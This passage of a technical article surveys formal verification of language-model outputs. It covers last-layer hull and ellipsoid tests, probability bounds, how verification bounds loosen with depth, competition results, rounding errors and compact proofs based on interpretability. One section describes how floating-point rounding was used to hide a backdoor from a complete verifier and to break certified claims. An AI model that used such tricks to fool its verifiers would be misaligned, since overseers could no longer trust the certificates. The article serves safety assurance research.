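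*Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* checked the silenced tokens of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against Wikipedia text in 34 languages, and the tokenizer never produced any of them. Many deployed systems also keep the output layer at higher precision, which avoids the effect. A certificate based on such a tie would depend on the tie-breaking rule.

No full check of a model released in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, but one should be feasible. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues needed two to three minutes to solve one linear programme for Olmo 3 8B, which has 100,352 output vectors of 4,096 numbers. Their programmes tested rankings of tokens, but a programme that tests whether a single token can rank first is about the same size. At that speed, testing every token would take one machine five to seven months. If the reflection search settles almost every token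 first, as it did for GPT-2, only a few programmes would need to be solved.

### The ellipsoid of possible outputs

So far h could be any vector, but real models normalise h before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which limits its length for every prompt. Before the learned scale is applied, RMSnorm gives every vector a length of √d, where d is its number of entries. These vectors lie on a sphere, which the learned scale stretches into an ellipsoid. In GPT-2, a learned offset also moves the ellipsoid's centre. The unembedding matrix then maps this ellipsoid to another ellipsoid in the space of logits.

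Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, tested this on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss by measuring how far outputs lay from each model's ellipsoid. Every output was closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude, even when they first adjusted the other models' outputs to satisfy the same linear constraints. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes the ellipsoid as the solutions of V − d linear equations and one quadratic equation. For the smallest GPT-2, the logits satisfy more than 49,000 such linear equations after every prompt.

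The ellipsoid is therefore a much tighter over-approximation of the possible logits than the whole space. But for a model with RMSnorm and no bias terms, it rules out no additional tokens under greedy decoding. Multiplying h by a positive number doesn't change the order of the logits, so only the direction of h matters, and an ellipsoid around the origin has a point in every direction.

The length of h matters once there is a bias term. If the fifth token in the example has a bias of 0.5, it has the highest logit at h = (0, 0), by 0.5 to 0, so the test with unrestricted h can't exclude it. But normalisation gives a two-entry h a length of √2, so the larger of |h₁| and |h₂| is at least 1. The fifth token's logit is at most 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so it is never the highest. An offset in the final normalisation has the same effect as a bias, because its inner product with each output vector is a constant.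 Models such as GPT-2 could therefore have tokens that can be excluded only by restricting h to the ellipsoid.

A proof for a real model must account for ε, a small constant that normalisation adds before dividing to avoid division by zero. It makes the normalised vector slightly shorter than √d, or much shorter if the original vector is tiny. In the example, the proof works as long as h is longer than about 1.18. A verifier must either prove such a lower limit on the length of h or allow the whole interior of the ellipsoid, including (0, 0), where the fifth token has the highest logit.

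Ganapavarapu (2025), in *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)*, also bounds what the earlier layers contribute. Each layer reads a normalised vector, which limits the length of what it adds through its residual connections. Adding up these limits gives a set that contains the logits for every prompt. However, each layer's bound is a ball around the origin, so their sum is too. That ball still contains every direction, so without bias terms it excludes no token that the hull test allows. Excluding more tokens would require showing that the layers can't produce certain directions.

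### Limits on probabilities

The limit on the length of h also means that no token's probability can fall below a certain floor. Let R be the greatest possible length of h, and let D be the greatest distance between two output vectors. Without bias terms, the logits of t and y differ by (wₜ − w_y)·h, which is at most RD. Softmax gives y the probability

p(y) = 1 / (1 + Σₜ exp(wₜ·h − w_y·h))

where the sum covers the V − 1 other tokens. Each term is at most exp(RD), so after every prompt

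p(y) ≥ 1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^(RD))

With GPT-2's vocabulary, the floor is about 10⁻⁹ if RD is 10 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ if RD is 20. RD may well be larger in practice, since R is about 28 in the smallest GPT-2 even before the learned scale and offset are applied.

Under plain sampling, no verifier can prove that a token's probability always stays below the floor, or that the probability of a string of r tokens always stays below the floor raised to the power r, because both claims are false. A service with a floor of one in a billion that samples a trillion tokens a day emits each token in the vocabulary at least a thousand times a day on average, including tokens that greedy decoding never chooses. The floor does not apply to samplers that discard unlikely tokens.

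For a token inside the hull, there is also a ceiling. Let H = −Σₜ λₜ ln λₜ, which is the entropy of the weights in its average and measures how evenly they are spread. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

Σₜ exp(wₜ·h) ≥ exp(w_y·h + H)

and therefore

p(y) ≤ 1 / (1 + e^H)

If w_y is an equally weighted average of m other vectors, e^H equals m and the ceiling is 1/(m + 1). In the five-token example without the bias, e^H is about 3.7, so the fifth token's probability never exceeds about 21%.

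A test that allows h = 0 can't prove a ceiling below 1/V on a token's probability, because at h = 0 all logits are equal and every token has probability 1/V. For GPT-2 this is about one in 50,000. Based on the last layer alone, a token that never appears under greedy decoding could still appear regularly under sampling.

### From tokens to text

Excluding a token does not exclude its text, because a model whose vocabulary contains single characters has other ways to write the same word. The Helsinki models can't produce the Russian stem for "preliminary" as one token under greedy decoding, but they may be able to build it from shorter tokens. Instead of relying on the last layer to exclude a token, an operator can more easily remove it from the choices at every step, but the same loophole remains.

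The test also can't exclude a string unless it excludes one of the string's tokens. After the first token, the model computes a new h from the longer text, and the last layer alone doesn't limit how this new h relates to the previous one. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) notes that the last layer constrains only the next token. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) divides the final vectors into regions according to the next n tokens they lead to. These regions shrink exponentially with n, until the transformer can no longer reach some of them. But when n is greater than 1, the regions depend on the vectors of the whole prompt, so finding them requires knowing the earlier layers.

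Improving the hull test would not help with most outputs that people worry about. A command that deletes files, for example, consists of common tokens, each of which is the model's top choice after some ordinary text. A sound verifier therefore can't rule out any of these tokens for every prompt. The model may still never produce them in that order after a particular system prompt, but to prove that, a verifier has to follow the computation through the layers.

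## Depth, size and computer arithmetic

A verifier that computes bounds layer by layer loses precision in each layer. One layer's output ranges are the next layer's input ranges, and wider input ranges give looser bounds. After two or three layers the bounds can still be tight enough for a proof, but after dozens they usually aren't.

### How looseness compounds

Suppose every layer multiplies the width of the ranges by the same factor. After 32 layers, a factor of 1.1 makes them about 21 times as wide, and a factor of 1.5 makes them about 430,000 times as wide. Small improvements per layer therefore matter a great deal in a deep model. For example, lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 makes the final ranges about one-ninth as wide.

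Measured factors have been closer to 1.5 than to 1.1. In GaLileo's tests on SST, the radius that CROWN-BaF could certify shrank by a factor of about 1.7 per layer between 6 and 12 layers. At that rate, the radius would be about one ten-millionth at 32 layers. Some of the decline may be because the deeper models, which were trained separately, are actually more sensitive.

Part of the factor comes from the width of the model. Suppose a matrix has random entries, scaled so that it preserves the length of a typical vector. If each of its d inputs can vary independently by δ, each output can vary by about 0.8√d times δ, because in the worst case all the contributions have the same sign. This multiplies the ranges by 22 if d is 768 and by 51 if d is 4,096. Zonotopes and linear bounds avoid this growth for variation that can be traced back to the input, but not for the slack that each nonlinear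 step adds, because that slack must be bounded by the worst case for every number separately.

Products loosen the bounds further, because their slack is proportional to the product of the two ranges' widths. As a toy model, suppose a range of width w becomes 1.1w + w² in the next layer. A width of 0.001 grows to only 0.026 after 32 layers, because the squared term hardly matters when w is small. A width of 0.01 stays below 1 for 26 layers but reaches about 3 trillion after 32. Real ranges stop growing earlier, since an attention weight always lies between 0 and 1, but by then the bounds are useless.

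Improvements in the bounds also compound from layer to layer. Huang and colleagues measured the ranges after each of the six sets of products in a three-layer classifier and found that the advantage of their optimised planes over the earlier ones grew with depth.

### Residual connections, outliers and normalisation

A residual connection passes a layer's input on unchanged, so uncertainty in the vector stays there unless the layer's output cancels it. Linear bounds can capture some of this cancellation, unlike intervals. Suppose the bounds on the layer's output widen the ranges by a fraction c at each residual connection. A model with 32 layers has 64 residual connections, so the ranges widen by a total factor of (1 + c)⁶⁴, which is about 23 for c = 0.05 and 117,000 for c = 0.2.

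Many large language models also have outlier activations, a few entries that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. These can make verification easier or harder, depending on how tightly the verifier can bound them. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one exactly 1,000 and the others each between −2 and 2. RMSnorm divides by the root mean square of the entries, which here lies between 15.6 and 15.8. The verifier can therefore bound the divisor to within 1%, even with loose bounds on the other entries. But if the outlier can lie anywhere between 500 and 1,500, the divisor ranges from 7.8 to 23.5, and the scale of every other entry becomes uncertain by a factor of three.

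Without a reliable outlier, wide ranges may include vectors close to zero. The only lower limit on the divisor is then √ε, where ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero. For ε = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, dividing by √ε multiplies errors by about 316. The verifier can limit the resulting ranges, because no normalised entry can exceed √d in magnitude, or 64 in this example, before the learned scale is applied. However, a range from −64 to 64 for every entry is too wide to prove anything useful, and a 32-layer model typically has 65 normalisation steps where this can happen.

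### What the bounds cost to compute

Let L be the number of layers, d the width, h the number of attention heads, k the number of free tokens and T the number of positions whose vectors depend on those tokens. The table shows how the work grows, ignoring constant factors and attention to fixed text.

| Method | Matrix steps | Attention between the T positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, or intervals | LTd² | LT²d |
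| Forward linear bounds | kLTd³ | kLT²d² |
| Backward linear bounds | L²T²d³ | hL²T³d² |

Forward bounds give every number in the network a coefficient for each of the kd entries of the free embeddings, so they take about kd times as much computation as running the network once. Backward bounds, as in CROWN, need a separate pass for every input to a nonlinear step, and each pass takes about as much computation as a run. Doubling the depth therefore quadruples the computation for backward bounds but doubles it for forward bounds.

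Measured times have grown faster than that. In Liu and colleagues' tests on SST, CROWN-BaF's average time rose from 1.05 seconds with three layers to 11.38 seconds with six. The time for their optimised planes rose almost as steeply.

Computing bounds for a full-size language model looks feasible. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. If the prompt ends with four free tokens followed by six fixed ones, ten positions are uncertain. Forward bounds would then take about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 20 seconds on one data-centre GPU working at full speed. Backward bounds would take one to two hours for the feed-forward parts, and longer with the attention scores.

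These estimates cover one bound for one set of prompts. If the verifier divided Llama's vocabulary into cells of 1,000 tokens, four free tokens would give 270 million combinations of cells, and computing forward bounds for all of them would take one GPU about 180 years. Many GPUs could share that work, but nothing suggests that the bounds would be tight enough after 32 layers to prove anything.

### The largest transformers verified so far

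The table compares Llama 3.1 8B with some of the deepest and widest transformers for which researchers have published certificates.

| Model | Layers | Width | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier, Zhang and colleagues | 12 | 128 | one word's embedding, slightly |
| Income classifier, Chen and colleagues | 10 | 8 | every word's embedding, very slightly |
| Sentiment classifier, Liu and colleagues | 6 | 512 | one word's embedding, slightly |
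| TinyBERT, Liu and colleagues | 4 | 312 | one word's embedding, slightly |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not verified | 32 | 4,096 | free tokens, each any of 128,256 |

Llama 3.1 8B accepts up to 131,072 tokens of context, while the classifiers read single sentences or short descriptions. It is also small by current standards. The largest model in its family has 126 layers. If each layer widened the ranges by a factor of only 1.1, they would end up 160,000 times as wide. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, give the loss of precision on larger models as one reason leading certifiers do not scale to language models.

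The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, tests verifiers under more controlled conditions. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe its transformer benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The benchmark consists of two image classifiers with two and three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The classifiers split each image into only 4 or 16 patches, which serve as tokens. The verifier has 100 seconds to prove that changing every pixel value by up to 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, cannot change the label.

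In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 cases, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. The benchmark leaves out images that a basic version of CROWN could verify and most of those that an attack could break, so the scores reflect performance on hard cases, not on all images.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes, the α in its name, with branch and bound. The β is a multiplier that lets the verifier use the condition defining a piece, which plain backward substitution ignores. Suppose the piece is h ≥ 0 and the verifier is computing a lower limit on the margin m. For any β ≥ 0, m is at least m − βh on that piece, so a lower limit on m − βh is also valid for m. In the earlier two-layer example, substitution gave −7.8 for the piece h₁ ≥ 0. With β = 1.9, m − βh₁ simplifies to 0.1x₁ − 4, which gives −4, the true minimum. The verifier can also split on nonlinear functions other than ReLUs, which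 transformers require.

A large number of parameters doesn't by itself prevent a proof. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 cases on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, proving 17 and finding a counterexample to the other. Three tools also settled every case for a set of image generators that includes vision transformers. The generators had only five inputs that could vary, so splitting the input ranges was practical. Four free tokens in Llama 3.1 8B would give 16,384 varying inputs, 4,096 per token.

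The 2026 competition used the same two image classifiers for its transformer benchmark, and α,β-CROWN again won overall. Ladner and colleagues report that the runner-up, Vibecheck, took two months to build with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If AI can help build a leading verifier that quickly, writing the software is probably not the main obstacle to verifying language models.

### Models built to be verified

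Developers can instead make the model easier to verify, for example by adding the verifier's bounds to the training objective. Gowal and colleagues did this for image classifiers, and Jia and colleagues did it for film-review classifiers. Both kinds of classifier became much easier to certify, but the review classifiers lost accuracy on unchanged texts.

There is less evidence about transformers. The three-layer image classifier in VNN-COMP was trained with a small penalty on interval bounds and reached 62% accuracy, compared with 60% for the two-layer one, which was trained without the penalty. The two models also differ in patch size and in the perturbations used in training, so the penalty's effect on accuracy is unclear. Ordinary classifiers exceed 95% on these images, but they are much larger.

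A language model could be trained in the same way to keep the margin of an unwanted output below zero for every allowed prompt, while its other outputs can still vary. But interval bounds stay narrow only if the weights are small or few of them matter at once, and the model needs the same weights to tell prompts apart.

#### Limiting Lipschitz constants

Another approach limits how much each layer can enlarge a change in its input. Training can constrain every weight matrix so that it never lengthens a vector, and each residual connection can output a weighted average of x and f(x) instead of their sum. If f never enlarges a change, neither does the average, so the bound no longer grows with depth.

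Newhouse, Hess and colleagues tried such limits in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025). With a constant below 10 for the whole network, a transformer with 145 million parameters correctly predicted 21% of tokens in internet text. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to let the bound on the constant rise to 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far smaller, but a proof can use only the bound.

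Even a Lipschitz constant of 10 would be too large to prove most claims about free tokens. If two tokens' embeddings are one unit apart, replacing one with the other could move the output by up to 10 units. A Lipschitz bound is better suited to small changes in the embeddings.

#### Replacing parts of the model

Shi and colleagues removed the division from normalisation, and the image classifiers in VNN-COMP use batch normalisation instead. After training, batch normalisation divides by stored constants, so it is affine and adds no slack.

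Further training also makes it possible to remove normalisation from a finished language model. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed it from every size of GPT-2, and the average prediction loss of the largest model rose by only 0.03. This remedy seems to reduce capability the least, although it also removes the cap that normalisation puts on the size of each entry.

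Softmax can also be replaced. Liu and colleagues mention work on sparsemax, which gives some positions a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so a solver can handle it exactly, but exact solving scales less well than computing bounds.

#### Verifying a smaller model

A shallow model may be good enough for simple tasks. Huang and colleagues' sentiment classifiers were 91.8% accurate on Yelp with one layer and 92.0% with three. On SST, they were 83.9% and 84.6% accurate. One layer is therefore a reasonable starting point for a certified sentiment classifier.

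An even smaller option is a network with about 4,000 parameters that classifies sentence vectors from a larger model. In VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases for two such networks, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for the other 647. But the proofs do not cover the larger model that produces the vectors.

Generating text is different, because small models are clearly worse at it. A certificate for a small model also proves nothing about a large one trained for the same task, unless someone proves that the two agree on every allowed prompt. That proof would again require bounds on the large model.

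### The model on paper and the model that runs

The bounds so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and so does adding another 1. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258. If this sum were the logit of an unwanted token and a competing token had a logit of 256, the order of addition would determine whether the unwanted token tied or won.

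Programs add numbers in different orders on different hardware, and even on the same GPU when the batch size changes. This is a likely reason Feng and Stiller saw a verdict change from safe to unsafe when they ran prompts in batches of eight. Bergsträßer and colleagues therefore assume a fixed order of evaluation when they apply their theorems to fixed-width arithmetic.

#### How a correct proof can fail

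Rounding can make a certificate wrong even if its mathematics is right. Suppose a network computes the margin

m = 0.5 − ((x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴)

for x = 1. In exact arithmetic, m is −0.5 and the unwanted token loses. But single precision, the usual 32-bit format, cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. The bracket becomes 0, m becomes 0.5, and the unwanted token wins.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used numerical errors of this kind to hide a backdoor from a supposedly complete verifier. Their attack requires a network designed for the purpose, but Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that ordinary trained networks are vulnerable too. They searched close to the boundary of a verifier's robustness claims and found inputs for which the claims were false.

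VNN-COMP has had similar trouble. Kaulen and colleagues report that the same counterexample can violate a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the 2025 results twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed by at most a millionth. With the tolerance, wrong answers rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. The increases of 12 and 18 match the number of properties that each tool had reported as proved in a test set with hidden counterexamples, so they are probably the same cases.

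A tolerance changes the property being checked, so it can also make a correct proof look wrong. The 2026 rules therefore let a counterexample refute a proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict is then reproducible but still depends on the software.

#### Rounding outwards

A verifier also makes rounding errors. The standard fix is to round outwards, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. Singh and colleagues built DeepZ this way, and PyRAT offers floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU. Rounding outwards usually widens the range by only a tiny amount if the verifier uses 64-bit numbers.

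The verifier must also allow for rounding in the model. For a sum of n products, the error is at most about nu times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one rounding. This bound holds for every order of addition, so it covers different machines that use the same number format. In single precision, u is 6 × 10⁻⁸, and for n = 4,096 the bound is 0.02% of the sum of absolute values. In bfloat16, u is 0.4% and the bound is 1,600%, which is too loose to be useful. GPUs usually add such products in single precision and round only the result to bfloat16, which reduces the error to about 0.4%.

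Later layers multiply these errors like any other uncertainty. Suppose each of 32 layers adds an error of u to numbers of size 1. If errors grow by a factor of 1.1 per layer, the bound on the final error is 0.8 in bfloat16 and 0.00001 in single precision. With a factor of 1.5, it is about 3,400 in bfloat16 and 0.05 in single precision. With a bound of 3,400, a verifier couldn't certify even one fixed prompt for all orders of addition. Actual rounding errors mostly cancel and are far smaller than these bounds.

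Someone who wants a certificate for a deployed model should therefore run it in single precision, which is slower and takes more memory, or in integer arithmetic. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits in the format. Many systems already round weights and activations to 8-bit integers, although softmax and normalisation usually still need floating-point numbers.

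A verifier can easily handle rounded weights by using the rounded values directly. It must use them, because a certificate for the original weights does not apply after the weights are compressed to 4 bits. Rounded activations are harder to handle, because rounding turns smooth functions into step functions that the bounds must enclose.

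## Proofs that use knowledge of how the model works

The verifiers described so far apply the same rules to every network and bound every part with equal precision, regardless of what the network has learned. A proof can be much shorter if its author knows which parts determine the output. Suppose that on every allowed prompt, one attention head lowers an unwanted token's margin by at least 10, and each of 1,000 other components raises it by at most 0.005. The margin is then at most −5, so crude bounds on the other components are enough.

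Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained network works by identifying the algorithms it has learned. A verifier uses such an explanation only to decide what to compute, and it checks the result against the actual weights. The proof is therefore sound even if the explanation is wrong, although it will then prove little or nothing.

### Finding the largest of K numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on transformers that read K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models have one layer with a single attention head, no feed-forward part and no normalisation. For K = 4, they trained 151 models from different random seeds. There are only about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible lists of four numbers, so they could run every model on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

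Apart from small effects of position, the logits of such a model are

Σᵢ αᵢ C(tᵢ) + D(t_K)

where αᵢ is the attention weight on the number tᵢ, C(t) lists how attending to t changes each of the 64 logits, and D depends only on the last number in the list.

The models use a simple algorithm. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, whatever the last number is. Attending to a number then mostly raises that number's own logit, and D has little effect. In the list 10, 60, 62, 5, the number 62 gets about 92% of the attention, so the model answers 62.

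Gross and colleagues used these facts to prove lower bounds on accuracy, meaning the share of lists for which the right number provably has the highest logit. Their first shortcut relies on the model having only one head. As in Feng and Stiller's one-head case, the right answer then beats a rival exactly when a sum with one term per position is positive. If the largest number and the last one are held fixed, replacing the smaller numbers in the other positions with copies of whichever has the lowest term never increases the sum. So checking lists with at most three different numbers is enough. This takes about four million times less computation than running every list, and the proof still covers 95.3% of them. It misses some of the others because it assumes the worst about the order of the numbers.

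A second shortcut puts all numbers well below the largest into one group and takes the worst case over the group. It also bounds D separately from the rest. This reduces the computation needed for the proof by about another factor of 16, but the certified accuracy falls to 70.2%.

Taking the worst case of each term separately ignores the dependencies between terms, just as interval arithmetic does for x − x. Gross and colleagues therefore move the average effect of a shared variable from one term to the other before taking the minima, so that it cancels. Without this step, the second shortcut certifies only 34.9%.

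The table shows the approximate number of arithmetic operations and the average accuracy proved for some of their 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Operations, K = 4 | Accuracy proved, K = 4 | Operations, K = 20 | Accuracy proved, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% | 3.6 × 10⁴⁴ | not feasible |
| At most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% | 5.4 × 10⁸ | 88.4% |
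| Small numbers grouped | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 56.1% |
| Also with simplified attention scores and D | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 61.0% | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 52.6% |
| Attention scores and D never computed in full | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 28.3% | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 32.1% |

The last two proofs would save computation only in larger models. For lists of 20 numbers, running the model on every list would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, whereas the proof in the second row took less than two minutes.

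A lower bound on accuracy is weaker than a certificate of absence, because a prompter could choose any input the proof doesn't cover. For K = 4, the 95.3% proof leaves about 790,000 lists uncovered, and a verifier could run the model on all of them. For K = 20, about 10³⁵ lists remain, which is far too many to check this way.

Some of the uncovered lists may also be real failures. A single 63 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a single 62, so four copies of 62 together get more than one 63. A list of four is too short to hold all five numbers, but if the ratio were the same in a model for longer lists, a list with many copies of 62 and one 63 would probably make it answer 62. Such lists are so rare among random ones that they hardly affect accuracy, but a single one would refute the claim that the model never gives a wrong answer.

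### Errors without structure

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues report is what they call structureless errors. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the difference looks like noise. If nobody knows how the noise in one part relates to the noise in another, a proof has to assume the errors combine in the worst possible way. With 1,000 unrelated errors of 0.01 each, the total is typically about 0.3, but the proof must allow for 10.

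The attention scores, for example, come from a product of several matrices, which is very close to a simple matrix in which each score depends only on the size of the number attended to. That component is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Multiplying the matrices takes most of the computation that a shorter proof is meant to avoid, so Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix separately. The errors were small, but the bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the actual effect, so the proof certified nothing useful. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

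The certified accuracy also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. Among proofs of the same kind, and so of similar length, it tended to be higher for models whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern.

### Two other small tasks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The 120 rearrangements give 14,400 input pairs. The networks have one hidden layer and no attention, but the method of proof is easy to transfer. The verifier builds an idealised network that exactly follows the explanation of how the real network works. The idealised network is symmetric, so a single run gives its margin on every input pair. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin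 exceeds that distance, the real network must give the right answer.

For 100 trained networks, the proof certified an average accuracy of 50.4%, with nearly 100% for about half of them and nothing for the rest. Inspection showed that 45 networks deviated from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. The average for the other 55 was 91.7%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input, and its advantage grows with the number of rearrangements.

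Wu and colleagues also turned an earlier explanation of the same networks into a proof, but the proof certified nothing for any of them. Experiments that altered parts of the networks had not exposed the explanation's gaps. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite this dispute as a reason to have explicit standards for explanations, and they consider compact proofs a promising method. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the explanation may be partly right and the bounds too loose.

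Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on a feed-forward layer, which the largest-number models lack. Their transformers add two numbers a and b modulo 59, with attention fixed so that both numbers get equal weight. The explanation treats each of the layer's 512 neurons as one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. For a frequency k that the model uses and a possible answer c, the exact area is

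∫ ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a+b−c))

with φ running from −π to π. This is largest when c is the right answer.

In Yip and colleagues' main model, the total area of the rectangles differs from the true area by 3% to 5% on average, depending on the frequency. The upper bound they can prove on this error is 48% to 70%, and computing it takes only about as many steps as the layer has weights. The bound is loose because it assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that the errors of all the rectangles are in the same direction. Many of the errors actually cancel, but Yip and colleagues do not know how to compute the cancellation efficiently. Their result bounds the error of one layer, so it doesn't prove that the model's answers are right.

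### A quote-closing circuit at GPT-2 scale

Interpretability researchers call a subset of a network's components and connections a circuit. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) checks claims about circuits with a solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic statements are true. In the main example, the circuit is given text with an open single or double quote and should prefer the matching closing quote.

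The first experiments used a model with about 8,000 parameters and 128 prompts per task. Somani then moved to a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which required several changes. Somani replaced softmax with sparsemax and the GELU with a piecewise linear function, and used further training to remove all 25 normalisation steps with almost no increase in prediction loss. Somani also replaced the attention pattern of each selected head with a short program that chooses where to attend based on the tokens and their positions, then retrained only the parts of the model that carry information through those heads.

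The verified circuit has three connections. They lead from the embeddings to the first feed-forward part, from there to the program-controlled head, and from that head to the logits. All other connections are set to zero. For this circuit and a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half of them with each kind of quote, Somani proved four properties:

- The circuit gives the correct closing quote a higher logit than the other one on every prompt.
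- Prompts that differ only in content irrelevant to the task lead to the same choice.
- Removing any one of the three connections changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every entry of the final vector changes by up to 0.01.

The last property can be tested exactly because the model has no final normalisation. The margin is therefore a linear function of the final vector, and the closed formula for linear bounds gives its exact minimum. The smallest certified radius was 0.015.

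The first property is a narrow claim of absence. It compares two tokens and ignores the other 50,000 or so, any of which might have a higher logit. It applies to the circuit with everything else switched off, not to the whole modified model or the original one. It holds only for the listed prompts, and the solver found an input outside the list on which the circuit behaves differently.

The verifier also checks the prompts one at a time, which took 67 seconds in total, so the method doesn't avoid enumerating prompts when tokens are free. Somani acknowledges that running the prompts would show which quote scores higher on each. The solver mainly adds the fourth property, which covers infinitely many vectors around each prompt's final vector.

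### Programs that allow exact answers

Verifying a program instead of a network can also avoid loose bounds. Jiang, Hague and colleagues do this with the counting language C-RASP. A C-RASP program that checks for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets read so far. It accepts the text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end.

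We can prove that this program never accepts text ending in an opening bracket. If it did, the counts would be equal after that bracket, so just before it there would have been one more closing bracket than opening ones, which the program forbids. This argument is exact and covers texts of every length. Jiang and colleagues automate such reasoning by translating C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and passing the result to Kind 2, an existing verification tool. If a property is false, the tool can return a text that violates it.

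The tests checked whether two programs accept the same texts, or whether one accepts only texts that the other accepts. In one test, the tool searched for a smaller program equivalent to a given one, and it succeeded for 15 of 18 languages within the 300-second limit. In another, it had to find a program that fit examples and met a given specification, and it succeeded for 11. Verification took 6 to 91 seconds in the successful runs.

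However, the tool learns the verified programs from examples, not from a transformer's weights. It makes random edits and mostly keeps those that help. As with a certificate for a smaller model, a proof about such a program applies to a transformer only if the two provably agree on every allowed prompt.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) works towards filling that gap by translating transformers into a related language, D-RASP. It proves that a restricted form of D-RASP, with rounded arithmetic and no information about positions, can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP. A certificate for the resulting program could then also hold for the transformer, provided that neither the translation nor any later simplification changed the output on any allowed prompt.

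### Could interpretability make certificates scale?

The hope is that the length of a proof will depend on how complicated the relevant mechanism is, rather than on the number of prompts or weights. This requires the behaviour to have a compact mechanism and the rest of the model to have a provably small effect on it.

The models that pick the largest number support the first premise, because all 151 use nearly the same simple algorithm. The evidence from larger models is mixed. Before building the quote circuit, Somani searched the GPT-2-sized model for existing circuits. Small circuits were often almost exact on new prompts, with scores such as 255 out of 256 or 511 out of 512, but that is not enough for a certificate. For a nearly identical task with square and curly brackets, the only circuit that was right on every new prompt used all 144 attention heads.

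The model also had a backup route for quotes. With both of the originally selected heads switched off, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Backup routes are a serious problem for a certificate of absence, because explaining why one route never produces the unwanted output does not rule out another route producing it.

A model may also never produce a string even though no specific mechanism prevents it. A model may have a mechanism that stops it from revealing a password, but it may fail to write some other string only because nothing in it makes that string likely. The proof would then have to cover everything that could make the string likely.

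Bounding a network's difference from an idealised model can work. For 45 of the 100 rearrangement networks, this method proved an accuracy of at least 95%. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits that provably keep their behaviour over a continuous range of inputs, or of activations outside the circuit. This is close to what a certificate needs, but the verifiers still have to bound the network, which remains difficult for wide ranges and many layers.

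The evidence against the second premise is stronger. In the main modular-addition model, the provable error was 11 to 16 times the actual error after one layer, and for the largest-number task, the proofs that required the least computation lost most of the accuracy. None of these compact proofs covers a transformer with more than one layer. Gross and colleagues regard scaling as an open question that depends largely on whether researchers can understand large models faithfully.

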